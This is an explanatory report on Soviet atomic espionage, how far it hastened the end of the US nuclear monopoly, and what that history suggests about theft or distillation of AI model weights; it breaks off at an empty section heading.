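# Atomic espionage, the end of the US nuclear monopoly, and what they suggest about leaked AI models

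## What was the American nuclear monopoly, and what would an AI leak be?

The American nuclear monopoly was the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with a test in New Mexico in July 1945 and ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, RDS-1, in Kazakhstan. According to William Burr (2019), an analyst at the National Security Archive, the Soviet test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected. Espionage was part of the reason. Several people inside the wartime bomb project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed secret information about it to Moscow.

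Did the early end of the monopoly make war between the United States and the Soviet Union more or less likely? Answering that requires a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened if one thing, here the espionage, had been different. A second question is whether the answer for the atomic bomb also applies to leaked artificial intelligence (AI) models. A small number of companies hold the most capable models, and a rival power might steal or copy them.

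### Fission and the two bomb materials

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, creating a chain reaction. If each fission causes an average of one more, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If each causes clearly more than one, the number of fissions grows with every round, and in a bomb the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second.

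A small lump of fissile material will not explode because too many neutrons escape through its surface without splitting atoms. Physicists call the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction the critical mass. Many of them at first thought a uranium bomb would need tons of material. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that it would need only kilograms if the uranium was highly enriched, meaning mostly uranium-235. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, arrived at 10 kilograms in a paper that went unpublished because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Both pairs had built on the same published article by Peierls, as the historian David Holloway recounted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The basic science was therefore never an American secret.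 OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history by the US Department of Energy, likewise states that any well-versed research physicist could see the scientific basis for a chain reaction.

The hard part was to obtain fissile material, the explosive substance of the bomb. Two kinds served in 1945. Uranium-235 occurs in nature, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two are the same element and behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by a difference in mass of about one per cent, and has to repeat the sorting many times over. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme) tried three ways of doing this in parallel, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

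Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, but used reactor fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control behind thick shielding. The project built its production reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State.

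Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to two sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending of $1,890 million, in the dollars of the time, to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge took $1,188 million and Hanford $390 million, together about 84 per cent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, took $74 million, or 4 per cent. K-25, an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, cost nearly seven times as much as all of Los Alamos. Brookings lists another $70 million for research and development separately, but adding all of it to the Los Alamos figure would still leave the laboratory's share below 8 per cent.

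Los Alamos produced two designs. In the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, a gun barrel fired one piece of uranium-235 into another to form more than a critical mass. That method fails with plutonium from a reactor, because the plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons. The reaction would start before the pieces had fully joined, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The laboratory therefore turned to the implosion design, in which shaped explosives surround a plutonium core and squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. The explosives must detonate at almost exactly the same time, or they force the core out to one side.

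Finding an arrangement that worked took many experiments. Once the staff had one, they could write down its dimensions, materials and timings, and a single person could carry them out of the laboratory. Some spies also described reactors or enrichment plants, but the recipients still had to build the plants, find uranium for them and wait for the product. According to official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

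### From the MAUD report to the Korean War

The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | The MAUD report, a secret British study of the uranium bomb, reaches Moscow |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders Soviet scientists to resume uranium research |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test: the United States explodes an implosion device in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima |
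| 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin turns the Soviet project into a crash programme |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests RDS-1 |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces the Soviet explosion |
| January 1950 | Klaus Fuchs confesses to espionage |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades South Korea |

The British government set up a committee of six physicists to check the calculation by Frisch and Peierls. Its MAUD report concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could have one within a few years. A Soviet agent in London passed the report on. OSTI says Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 of British and American talk of a bomb, while Holloway says the report itself arrived in October. Both can be right, since word of the project could have reached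 Moscow before the report did. Moscow did nothing with the information at first. The German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the police, suspected a trap.

The wartime project that followed was small. In its September order *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), Stalin's State Committee of Defence told the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on fission, set up a special laboratory, build an installation for the work, and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, or fewer, were working on the project in early 1945. That May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, asked for another 400.

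Stalin expanded the Soviet atomic project after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, he signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria, only two of them scientists. The committee was responsible for geological surveys, for uranium deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and for building the plants and the bomb itself. The edict's last clause put Beria in charge of foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, so he oversaw both espionage and construction.

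In June 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) ordered a new design bureau to develop two weapons, under the cover name of jet engines. RDS-1 was to be the counterpart of the American plutonium bomb, and RDS-2 of the uranium gun bomb. RDS-1 was due to be ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948, but the bureau missed that date by twenty months. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the test still came several years before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable. According to OSTI, the device was virtually identical in design to the one at Trinity.

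Truman's statement of September 1949 (Truman Library, 1949) was short and deliberately calm. He told Americans that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, and that it had always expected other nations to develop atomic energy in time. He also reminded them that in November 1945 he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. The official position had long been that the monopoly would end, but American analysts had misjudged the date.

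The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly but not American superiority. The United States already had a stockpile, while the Soviet Union, by Holloway's account, had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November and for a third on 28 December. Parity, a rough equality of forces, was still many years away. This matters for the Korean War because the Soviet Union still had very few bombs when the war began, with Stalin's approval, ten months after the test.

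### Preventive war and pre-emption

A country that alone holds a decisive weapon, and expects to lose that monopoly, may be tempted to fight while it still has the advantage. That would be a preventive war, in which one side attacks now because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. A pre-emptive strike is a response to an attack that the striking side believes is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, illustrates the difference with two Israeli cases. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt was pre-emptive, because Israel believed Egypt was about to attack. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq as a preventive measure, to remove a danger that was still some years away.

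Politicians often blur "pre-emptive" and "preventive". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 spoke of "preemptive" attack on states that were still developing weapons, which in the older usage would mostly be preventive. The difference matters legally because international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. RAND nevertheless treats them as two ends of a scale, because in both cases a government weighs how certain it is that the enemy will attack if left alone, and how much better off it would be if it attacked first. In the preventive case, the advantage of attacking first depends on how far the balance of strength would shift before the enemy chose to fight.

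On these definitions, an American attack between 1945 and 1949 to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, because Moscow had no atomic strike to launch. Some Western figures urged such a war. The prospect of a Soviet bomb was the argument for attacking soon, but once that bomb existed, the United States lost the chance to attack a country that could not retaliate with atomic weapons.

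### AI models and how they can leak

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in the output. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can write prose or computer code that no programmer spelled out for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars for data, skilled staff and computing power.

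A model's weights are the very large file of numbers that training produces. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable chips and feeds in a question, and the chips compute an answer. This is called inference, and a single answer takes only a minute fraction of the computing that training took. Inference for millions of users still requires a great many chips, so the weights alone are of little use to someone without hardware. Someone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation for this reason. The developer still has the original and may not know that a copy exists.

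A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model on the answers. The developer's model learns part of what the other model can do, especially in the areas the questions covered.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when the stronger model belongs to someone who has not agreed to it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it based the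 attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the matter and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), who reported the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it within a years-long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

In this report, AI leakage means that a rival obtains a developer's model weights, methods or capabilities without the developer's consent. Hackers may steal the weights from a company's servers. An employee may hand over the weights or the methods behind them, such as how the company prepares its data and its unpublished training techniques. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on only capabilities. The lack of consent distinguishes leakage from other ways AI spreads, such as developers publishing their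 weights, or rivals learning from research papers or finding the same methods independently. The line can be hard to draw in practice, since a laboratory that distils a competitor's model may have paid for every answer and broken only the terms of service.

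## What did the spies give Moscow, and why?

The information Moscow received about the bomb varied greatly in value. The simplest was that Britain and the United States thought a bomb was possible and were trying to build one. Soviet physicists could work out for themselves that a bomb was possible, and after Hiroshima everyone knew. It was more useful to learn which methods of producing fissile material and setting off a bomb were working, because Soviet scientists could then skip the others. The most detailed material was drawings, measurements and plant data that engineers could use to copy a particular machine or weapon.

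In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a Russian-born theorist who had written a famous paper with Albert Einstein, brought a memorandum on uranium enrichment to the Soviet embassy in Washington. He wanted a leading scientific post in the Soviet Union but did not get one. As the historian John Earl Haynes explained in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Soviet intelligence had plenty of theorists at home and wanted people who were turning the theory into a working bomb.

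### The evidence for the spying

Much of the evidence comes from Venona, an American project that decrypted cables between Moscow and its intelligence officers in the United States. British codebreakers later joined the project, and the US government released the results in 1995. Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist with access to Soviet intelligence archives, copied extracts and wrote summaries in more than a thousand pages of notebooks, which became public in 2009. There are also confessions from Fuchs, David Greenglass, Alan Nunn May and the courier Harry Gold.

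These records cover some spies much better than others. Two rival Soviet services ran atomic spies, the army's GRU and a civilian service that Haynes calls the KGB, although that name came later. Haynes says historians know almost nothing about the GRU's operations and still haven't matched several code names in the Venona cables to real people. Even Moscow did not know who some of its sources were. According to OSTI, a stranger left a package of secret Manhattan Project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944 and hurried off. Soviet intelligence tried and failed to identify him.

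The table lists seven men whom historians have named as sources.

| Source | Position | When he passed information | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister who oversaw atomic research | Autumn 1941 | KGB files; he denied it |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | Late 1941 to early 1949, with gaps | Venona, his confession, Gold's confession |
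| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | From autumn 1944 | Venona, Vassiliev's notebooks, a partial admission in 1997 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | From the winter of 1944–45 | His confession, Gold's confession, Venona |
| Alan Nunn May | Physicist on the British-Canadian project | 1945 | A Soviet defector's papers, his confession |
| George Koval | Army technician at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | Until 1946 | Fragments about the GRU |
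| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | About 1944–46 | An FBI informant, a hidden microphone, one message in Vassiliev's notebooks |

### Cairncross and the first warning

Cairncross belonged to the "Cambridge Five", a group of British spies who had met as students. His employer, Lord Hankey, chaired the committee that supervised British atomic research, so papers such as the MAUD report came through his office. In 1993 Cairncross denied ever passing on atomic information, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, KGB files that Russia opened in the late 1990s name him as the agent who supplied secret British government papers on organising the atomic work. He may not have been the only source, since OSTI notes that Donald Maclean, another of the five, sent word of the bomb at about the same time.

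Moscow also used Cairncross to check a rumour. Late in 1941 a communist doctor in New York told the KGB that a friend at Columbia University had let slip that the Nobel laureate Harold Urey was about to leave for London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. The New York officers did not understand this but passed it on, and Cairncross confirmed the visit. Moscow then sent New York the names of leading American scientists to approach. According to Haynes, none of the approaches succeeded.

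In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that British and American publications on fission had suddenly stopped appearing. He took this as a sign of secret work.

### Enrichment plants and reactors

Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and first reported on British research. His first American assignment, in New York, concerned gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so the gas on the far side is a tiny bit richer in them. A plant has to repeat this step thousands of times.

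Fuchs had worked on the diffusion process himself. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, an article issued by Los Alamos National Laboratory, quotes him as saying that he developed the theory of the plant's control system. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report prepared for the US Congress, described him as one of three Britons with complete access to the diffusion work at Columbia. He began meeting Gold in New York in February 1944, and according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he handed over fifty pages at a meeting in March.

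Diffusion proved so much better than the other two enrichment methods the Manhattan Project tried that the United States used almost nothing else after the war. The Joint Committee argued that the Soviets could therefore avoid many costly false leads. That is probably right, but in early 1944 Fuchs could not yet tell Moscow which method would prove best. According to a Soviet report from that time, quoted by Spartacus Educational, he expected diffusion to serve only as a first stage, with an electromagnetic process completing the enrichment. He also thought the July 1945 target date for diffusion was optimistic.

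Other sources supplied some information. Russell McNutt, an engineer at Kellex, the firm designing the diffusion plant, worked for the Soviets from New York. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and would not leave it. Koval was better placed but is harder to assess. Born in America, he had moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, taken an engineering degree in Moscow and joined the GRU, which sent him back as an industrial spy. The US Army then drafted him and, by luck for the GRU, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge. Haynes calls him an active source until 1946 but doubts how much of the story is reliable. In 1944 the FBI found notes on Oak Ridge experiments in the New York apartment of a GRU officer. They may have come from Koval, or from Seborer, who was also at Oak Ridge then.

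The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which requires reactors, and what Fuchs knew about production mainly concerned uranium. Nunn May knew more about reactors. He worked on the Canadian project and visited the Chicago laboratory that helped design the Hanford reactors three times. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer about a milligram or less each of uranium-235 and uranium-233, another fissile isotope. The samples got a lot of newspaper coverage, but the Joint Committee thought his written report on atomic energy was far more helpful to Moscow. This seems right, since such small samples could help with laboratory measurements but not with building a reactor.

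His colleague Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, knew at least as much. The Joint Committee could say only that he might have passed reactor data before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. OSTI stated decades later that he did, though Pontecorvo continued to deny it.

### How implosion works

An implosion bomb is built in layers around a ball of plutonium too small, at its normal density, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The detonation proceeds inward:

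1. An electrical circuit fires detonators all over the outside of a sphere of high explosive at the same moment.
2. A wave of detonation spreads from each of these points, bulging outward like a ripple. If such waves reached the core unaltered, they would strike it unevenly and squirt metal out between them.
3. Blocks called explosive lenses prevent this. Each combines a faster and a slower explosive, so that the middle of the wave falls behind its edges and the curve turns inside out. Together the blocks produce one spherical wave that closes on the centre.
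4. The wave drives a heavy metal shell, the tamper, inward and squeezes the plutonium. The tamper also reflects escaping neutrons and holds the core together a little longer.
5. A small source at the centre releases neutrons when the plutonium is close to its densest, and the chain reaction begins.

Squeezing helps because it packs the nuclei closer together. If the density doubles, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus halves. A sphere is just critical when its radius equals a fixed number of these distances, so the critical radius is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the density. Mass is volume times density, so the critical mass is proportional to (1/ρ)³ × ρ, or 1/ρ², and doubling the density cuts it to a quarter.

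If a ball contains three-quarters of a critical mass and the explosives raise its density by half, the critical mass falls by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. The same plutonium now amounts to about 1.7 critical masses. The rule is exact only for a bare sphere. In a real bomb, the tamper changes the numbers but not the principle.

The implosion design was valuable because the gun method fails with plutonium. A country with reactors but no implosion design had the material for a bomb but no way to explode it. The design also used less plutonium when it was very scarce, though it didn't help a country produce any.

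### Four spies at Los Alamos

Until Fuchs moved from New York to Los Alamos in August 1944, he did not know about the implosion design, plutonium's use in weapons or even the Hanford reactors, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. American secrecy had kept one of Moscow's best sources ignorant of half the project. That secrecy stopped working once he joined the laboratory's scientific staff, who could attend meetings across its divisions.

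Hall probably reported on implosion before he did. Hall, a 19-year-old physicist and Harvard graduate, contacted Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944. He handed over a report on the laboratory and named its leading people. Late that year he gave his former room-mate, Saville Sax, a sheet describing the implosion principle. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* reports that his biographers, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, concluded that this was the first Moscow heard of it. In August 1945 another courier, Lona Cohen, collected a sketch and documents from him in Albuquerque. She hid the papers in a tissue box before discovering that agents were searching train passengers. She distracted the police by pretending to have mislaid her ticket, and they handed her the box, thinking she had forgotten it.

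Gold had meanwhile lost track of Fuchs. He later told the FBI that they met again early in 1945 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then in Santa Fe that June and September. In a cable of 10 April 1945, which Venona decrypted, Moscow called Fuchs's information very valuable and mentioned details of the explosive method of setting off the bomb. Fuchs later supplied sketches and dimensions. In his statement of January 1950, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he described passing on the principle of the plutonium bomb as "the worst I have done".

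The two Army technicians each knew one part of the mechanism. Greenglass made moulds for the explosive lenses. He gave Gold sketches and descriptions of them, along with the names of people at the laboratory who might agree to spy. He later testified that he had also supplied a diagram of the whole bomb. He was not a scientist, and his understanding of the whole bomb was much less reliable than his knowledge of the moulds. But he could describe the shape of a component as a workshop made it, which a theorist might not think to record.

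Seborer worked on the circuit that fired the detonators. Nobody outside government knew he was a spy until Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019) matched him to a source code-named "Godsend" in Vassiliev's notebooks. Their main witness was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York. In 1955 he told a fellow communist, who was secretly working for the FBI, that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb".

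That sounds like a layman's boast, and a KGB message of 1947 gives a different impression, reporting that the ring Godsend belonged to had "hardly been used" for espionage. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the ring may have worked for the GRU before the KGB took it over, which would explain the difference. Carr found no record of what Seborer stole, but judged from Seborer's duties that his information was worth about as much as Greenglass's. He rejected a *New York Times* claim that Seborer had known more than the other three, because Fuchs understood the physics of the implosion and Seborer at best understood a few electronic parts.

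### Checking one spy against another

Beria had reasonably suspected a trap when the first British papers arrived, because a single source may exaggerate, misunderstand what he has seen, or be working for the other side. Haynes calls the combination of Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass ideal because it gave Moscow a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist describing the same weapon. None of them knew the others were spying, so they could not have agreed on a story.

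The spies all worked in the same laboratory, so agreement among their reports could not rule out that its managers had planted false data widely enough to fool every one of them. The explosion at Nagasaki reduced that worry by proving that a plutonium bomb worked. The separate reports then gave Soviet scientists reason to believe that their papers described that bomb.

Mistakes in Stalin's service could be fatal. Haynes recounts that during the purges of the late 1930s, Stalin recalled most of the senior KGB officers in the United States and had them shot. By early 1941 only one experienced officer remained, and his deputy had instructions to persuade him to go home so that Moscow could shoot him too. The scientists answered to Beria, and in August 1949 they had plutonium for only one bomb, so a failed test would have left them with nothing to show him. An American design that had already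 worked, and that several people had described independently, was much safer than a new one.

Soviet scientists still did not take the intelligence on trust. In a reply to a reader in *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) argued that they redid all the work themselves, which makes it hard to say how much effort the spies saved. He added that they had to work out most of how to produce fissile material on their own. Moscow also sent questions back, asking in the April cable about Fuchs's report whether the bomb relied on fast or slow neutrons.

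The information could still help the Soviet scientists even though they repeated the work, because a team that checks a known answer does not have to search for it. Carr records that Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapon scientists, said after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. The Harvard historian Mark Kramer went further, saying in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage had helped the Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge".

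### Why they did it

Few of the spies did it for money. OSTI found that most acted out of ideology and approached Soviet intelligence themselves. The Soviet Union was also an ally then, and was doing much of the fighting against Germany. Nunn May was a communist, but his lawyer argued in court that Churchill's statement offering Russia technical help had also influenced him. Greenglass said later that he had been "young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist". Gold, the courier, seems to have cared less about politics. Wellerstein describes him as desperate for approval, and says the Soviets managed him with encouragement and that he later told the FBI everything because he wanted its agents to like him.

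Fuchs had been a party member since 1930, according to the Nuclear Museum, and had risked his life as a communist student while the Nazis were coming to power. He spied out of the same loyalty. Spying also required him to deceive people he liked. In his confession he described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for secrets, and called this "controlled schizophrenia". He said he began to doubt what he was doing and to hold some information back at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory where he worked after the war. He had come to admire the firmness and decency of his English colleagues. The doubts may have been real, but he was speaking to an interrogator and had reason to play down his recent spying. Haynes says he did minimise what he had done in England. By his own account he was still handing over material in early 1949.

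Hall gave a different reason. In a written statement in the 1990s, he said, "It seemed to me that an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented." He had been particularly worried about what might happen if a depression followed the war. His family had suffered in the previous depression.

A person could accept this argument without admiring the Soviet Union. A government that alone has atomic bombs can use them, or threaten to, without fearing the same in return, and its institutions may become less moderate after it acquires them. If a second country has the bomb, the first has a strong reason to hold back. The danger was real, since some Western figures did urge an attack on the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described how a scientist might go from this argument to espionage. He would have to believe that the bomb made war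 unwinnable, that international control was desirable but unattainable, and that the United States might act aggressively while it was ahead. Sharing the secret could then seem the lesser evil.

The weak point in Hall's reasoning in 1944 was his belief about international control, which no government had yet tried to negotiate. He was also deciding alone, in secret and at 19, to strengthen a dictatorship without being able to predict what it would do with the bomb. The later outcome does not show whether he had good grounds for the decision.

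Hall's later account does not quite match what he did. In 1997 he wrote that he had contemplated only one brief encounter with a Soviet agent, to say that the bomb project existed, and that things had not turned out that way. But he brought a report on Los Alamos to his first contact and wrote out the implosion principle soon afterwards. Wellerstein is also suspicious of Hall's explanation because talk of a balance of power came more easily in 1997 than in 1944, and he thinks youthful arrogance may have played a large part. Hall was also a communist. He may sincerely have feared an American monopoly, and his politics would have made it easier to trust Stalin's government with the means of ending it.

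## How much sooner did the Soviet bomb come because of espionage?

Hall said he wanted the American monopoly to end. Published estimates of how much sooner it ended because of him and the other spies run from almost nothing to about three years. Nobody can measure the difference, because that would mean comparing the August 1949 test with the one the Soviets would have carried out without espionage.

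Washington's surprise at the Soviet bomb shows only that American analysts had misjudged the date, so it is a poor measure of how much time espionage saved. The bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedules. Kurchatov first planned to have it ready in 1947, according to Holloway's interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The government later ordered it for January 1948, and then for March 1949.

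Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early estimate in November 1950. He told an American magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and he said Fuchs "knew all about it". He was well placed to judge what the secrets were worth to someone who lacked them, but he didn't know what happened inside the Soviet laboratories, so he could not tell how much they had used what Fuchs sent.

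Holloway did have Soviet sources. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book of that name, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence, which would mean that espionage saved two to three years. It also says, more loosely, that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the programme, and it gives no calculation for either figure. Holloway argues that Soviet physicists were good enough to build the bomb alone, as their pre-war work on chain reactions and their later hydrogen bomb showed, but that intelligence spared them many steps. He quotes Kurchatov, who wrote to a senior official that espionage had allowed his scientists "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Kurchatov is a good witness because he saw all the intelligence and was not writing for the public,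 but he did not estimate how much time it saved.

The main doubter is Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton. His book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) left open whether the spies had saved Moscow any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received, though he granted that the spies had spared them a lot of uncertainty. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), he said that the Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without the spies. He said the stolen papers arrived haphazardly and some were badly out of date. They were all in English, and none gave the scale of the factories the Soviet Union would need. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check the papers, and only the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could read them, after signing a promise of secrecy.

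All this must have slowed the work. But Gordin also said that Fuchs and Hall had supplied only the basic idea of implosion, without formulas or scales, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway found that Fuchs had provided a sketch of the bomb and its components with important dimensions. The intelligence also influenced the work despite the secrecy, because Kurchatov used it to suggest promising lines of research at meetings. His colleagues did not know where the suggestions came from and credited him with remarkable intuition.

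### Where the uranium came from

The Soviet Union needed uranium before it could use any bomb design, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get it. They knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia, which could not produce much. Stalin's government had ordered the creation of a uranium industry in November 1942, but little had come of it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study based on Russian publications, reports that the mines had only 565 workers in April 1945, including the builders. There were no roads, so donkeys and occasionally camels carried the ore along mountain paths in the Pamirs.

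Kurchatov's first experimental reactor alone needed about 50 tons of pure uranium. He had to build it first because engineers would use its measurements to decide the size and layout of the plutonium reactors. The first Soviet ingot of pure uranium metal, made in December 1944, weighed little more than a kilogram.

Uranium captured in Germany made up the shortage. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton, sent to inspect what was left of the German atomic project, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. The Germans had taken part of it from occupied Belgium. Pure uranium oxide is roughly 85 per cent uranium by weight, so the find more than covered the 45 tons of uranium used in the reactor, which started on 25 December 1946. Khariton told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, it had saved them a year on that reactor.

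This is second-hand, and a year saved on an experimental reactor does not necessarily mean a year saved on the bomb. But the plutonium reactors depended on the experimental one, so much of the time saved probably carried over. If so, the captured oxide saved about as much time as Fuchs did by Dean's lower estimate.

To make plutonium in quantity, the Soviet Union needed far more ore. In 1946 it found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia, on the side that Soviet troops occupied. Mines in Eastern Europe supplied most of the early project's uranium. Prospecting and mining took much of the project's labour. According to official figures for 1951, about 200,000 of its more than 600,000 people were mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 were in construction,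 and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, reactors, enrichment plants and similar facilities. These figures date from two years after the first test, so they are a better guide to proportions than to the number of people who built RDS-1.

The first Soviet plutonium reactor started in June 1948 near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Holloway recalled in his interview that problems then closed it for a year. That seems long, since the bomb test came only fourteen months after the reactor started, but *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), his review of a Russian engineer's account, also mentions start-up trouble. The spies had not given Soviet engineers a way round such problems.

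### The Western attempt to corner uranium

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, helped cause the shortage. He believed uranium was rare and tried to keep it in Western hands. According to Gordin, he gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known deposits, most of them in the Belgian Congo or Brazil. Holloway remembered Groves claiming about 90 per cent, for uranium and thorium together. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide, ten times as much as Khariton's team found, from a part of Germany that was about to pass to the Soviet Union. On Groves's orders, bombers had already hit the plant near Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project.

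But Groves could corner only the deposits people knew about. Before physicists discovered fission, uranium was used mainly in pottery glazes, and few people had looked for it. Once governments wanted it, prospectors found it in many kinds of rock. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a set of essays on Gordin's book, note that American planners counted on controlling the ore without knowing much about Soviet deposits. Dean said in 1950 that the Saxon and Czech deposits were running out very fast, but that the Soviet Union had others, which he preferred not to discuss. The Soviet Union eventually found all the uranium it needed. The American policy delayed the Soviet bomb, probably mostly in its early stages, but could not prevent it.

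Espionage further weakened the policy. The simpler of the two American designs, the gun bomb, needs highly enriched uranium, and Soviet plants produced none until 1951. A reactor can make plutonium from unenriched uranium, but that plutonium does not work in a gun bomb. Fuchs and Hall both warned Moscow of this, and Gordin, despite his doubts, calls their warning crucial. He also argued in his book that the Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but that extracting enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen implosion design therefore let the Soviet Union make a bomb from the uranium it had found, without waiting for its enrichment plants.

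This help had limits, because a reactor needs tens of tons of uranium before it makes a useful amount of plutonium. The Soviet government was worried enough about uranium supply to open another laboratory in December 1945 for reactors that slow neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite. Such reactors need ten to fifteen times less uranium. The laboratory finished its first experimental reactor in April 1949, too late to help with RDS-1.

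### Copying the American bomb

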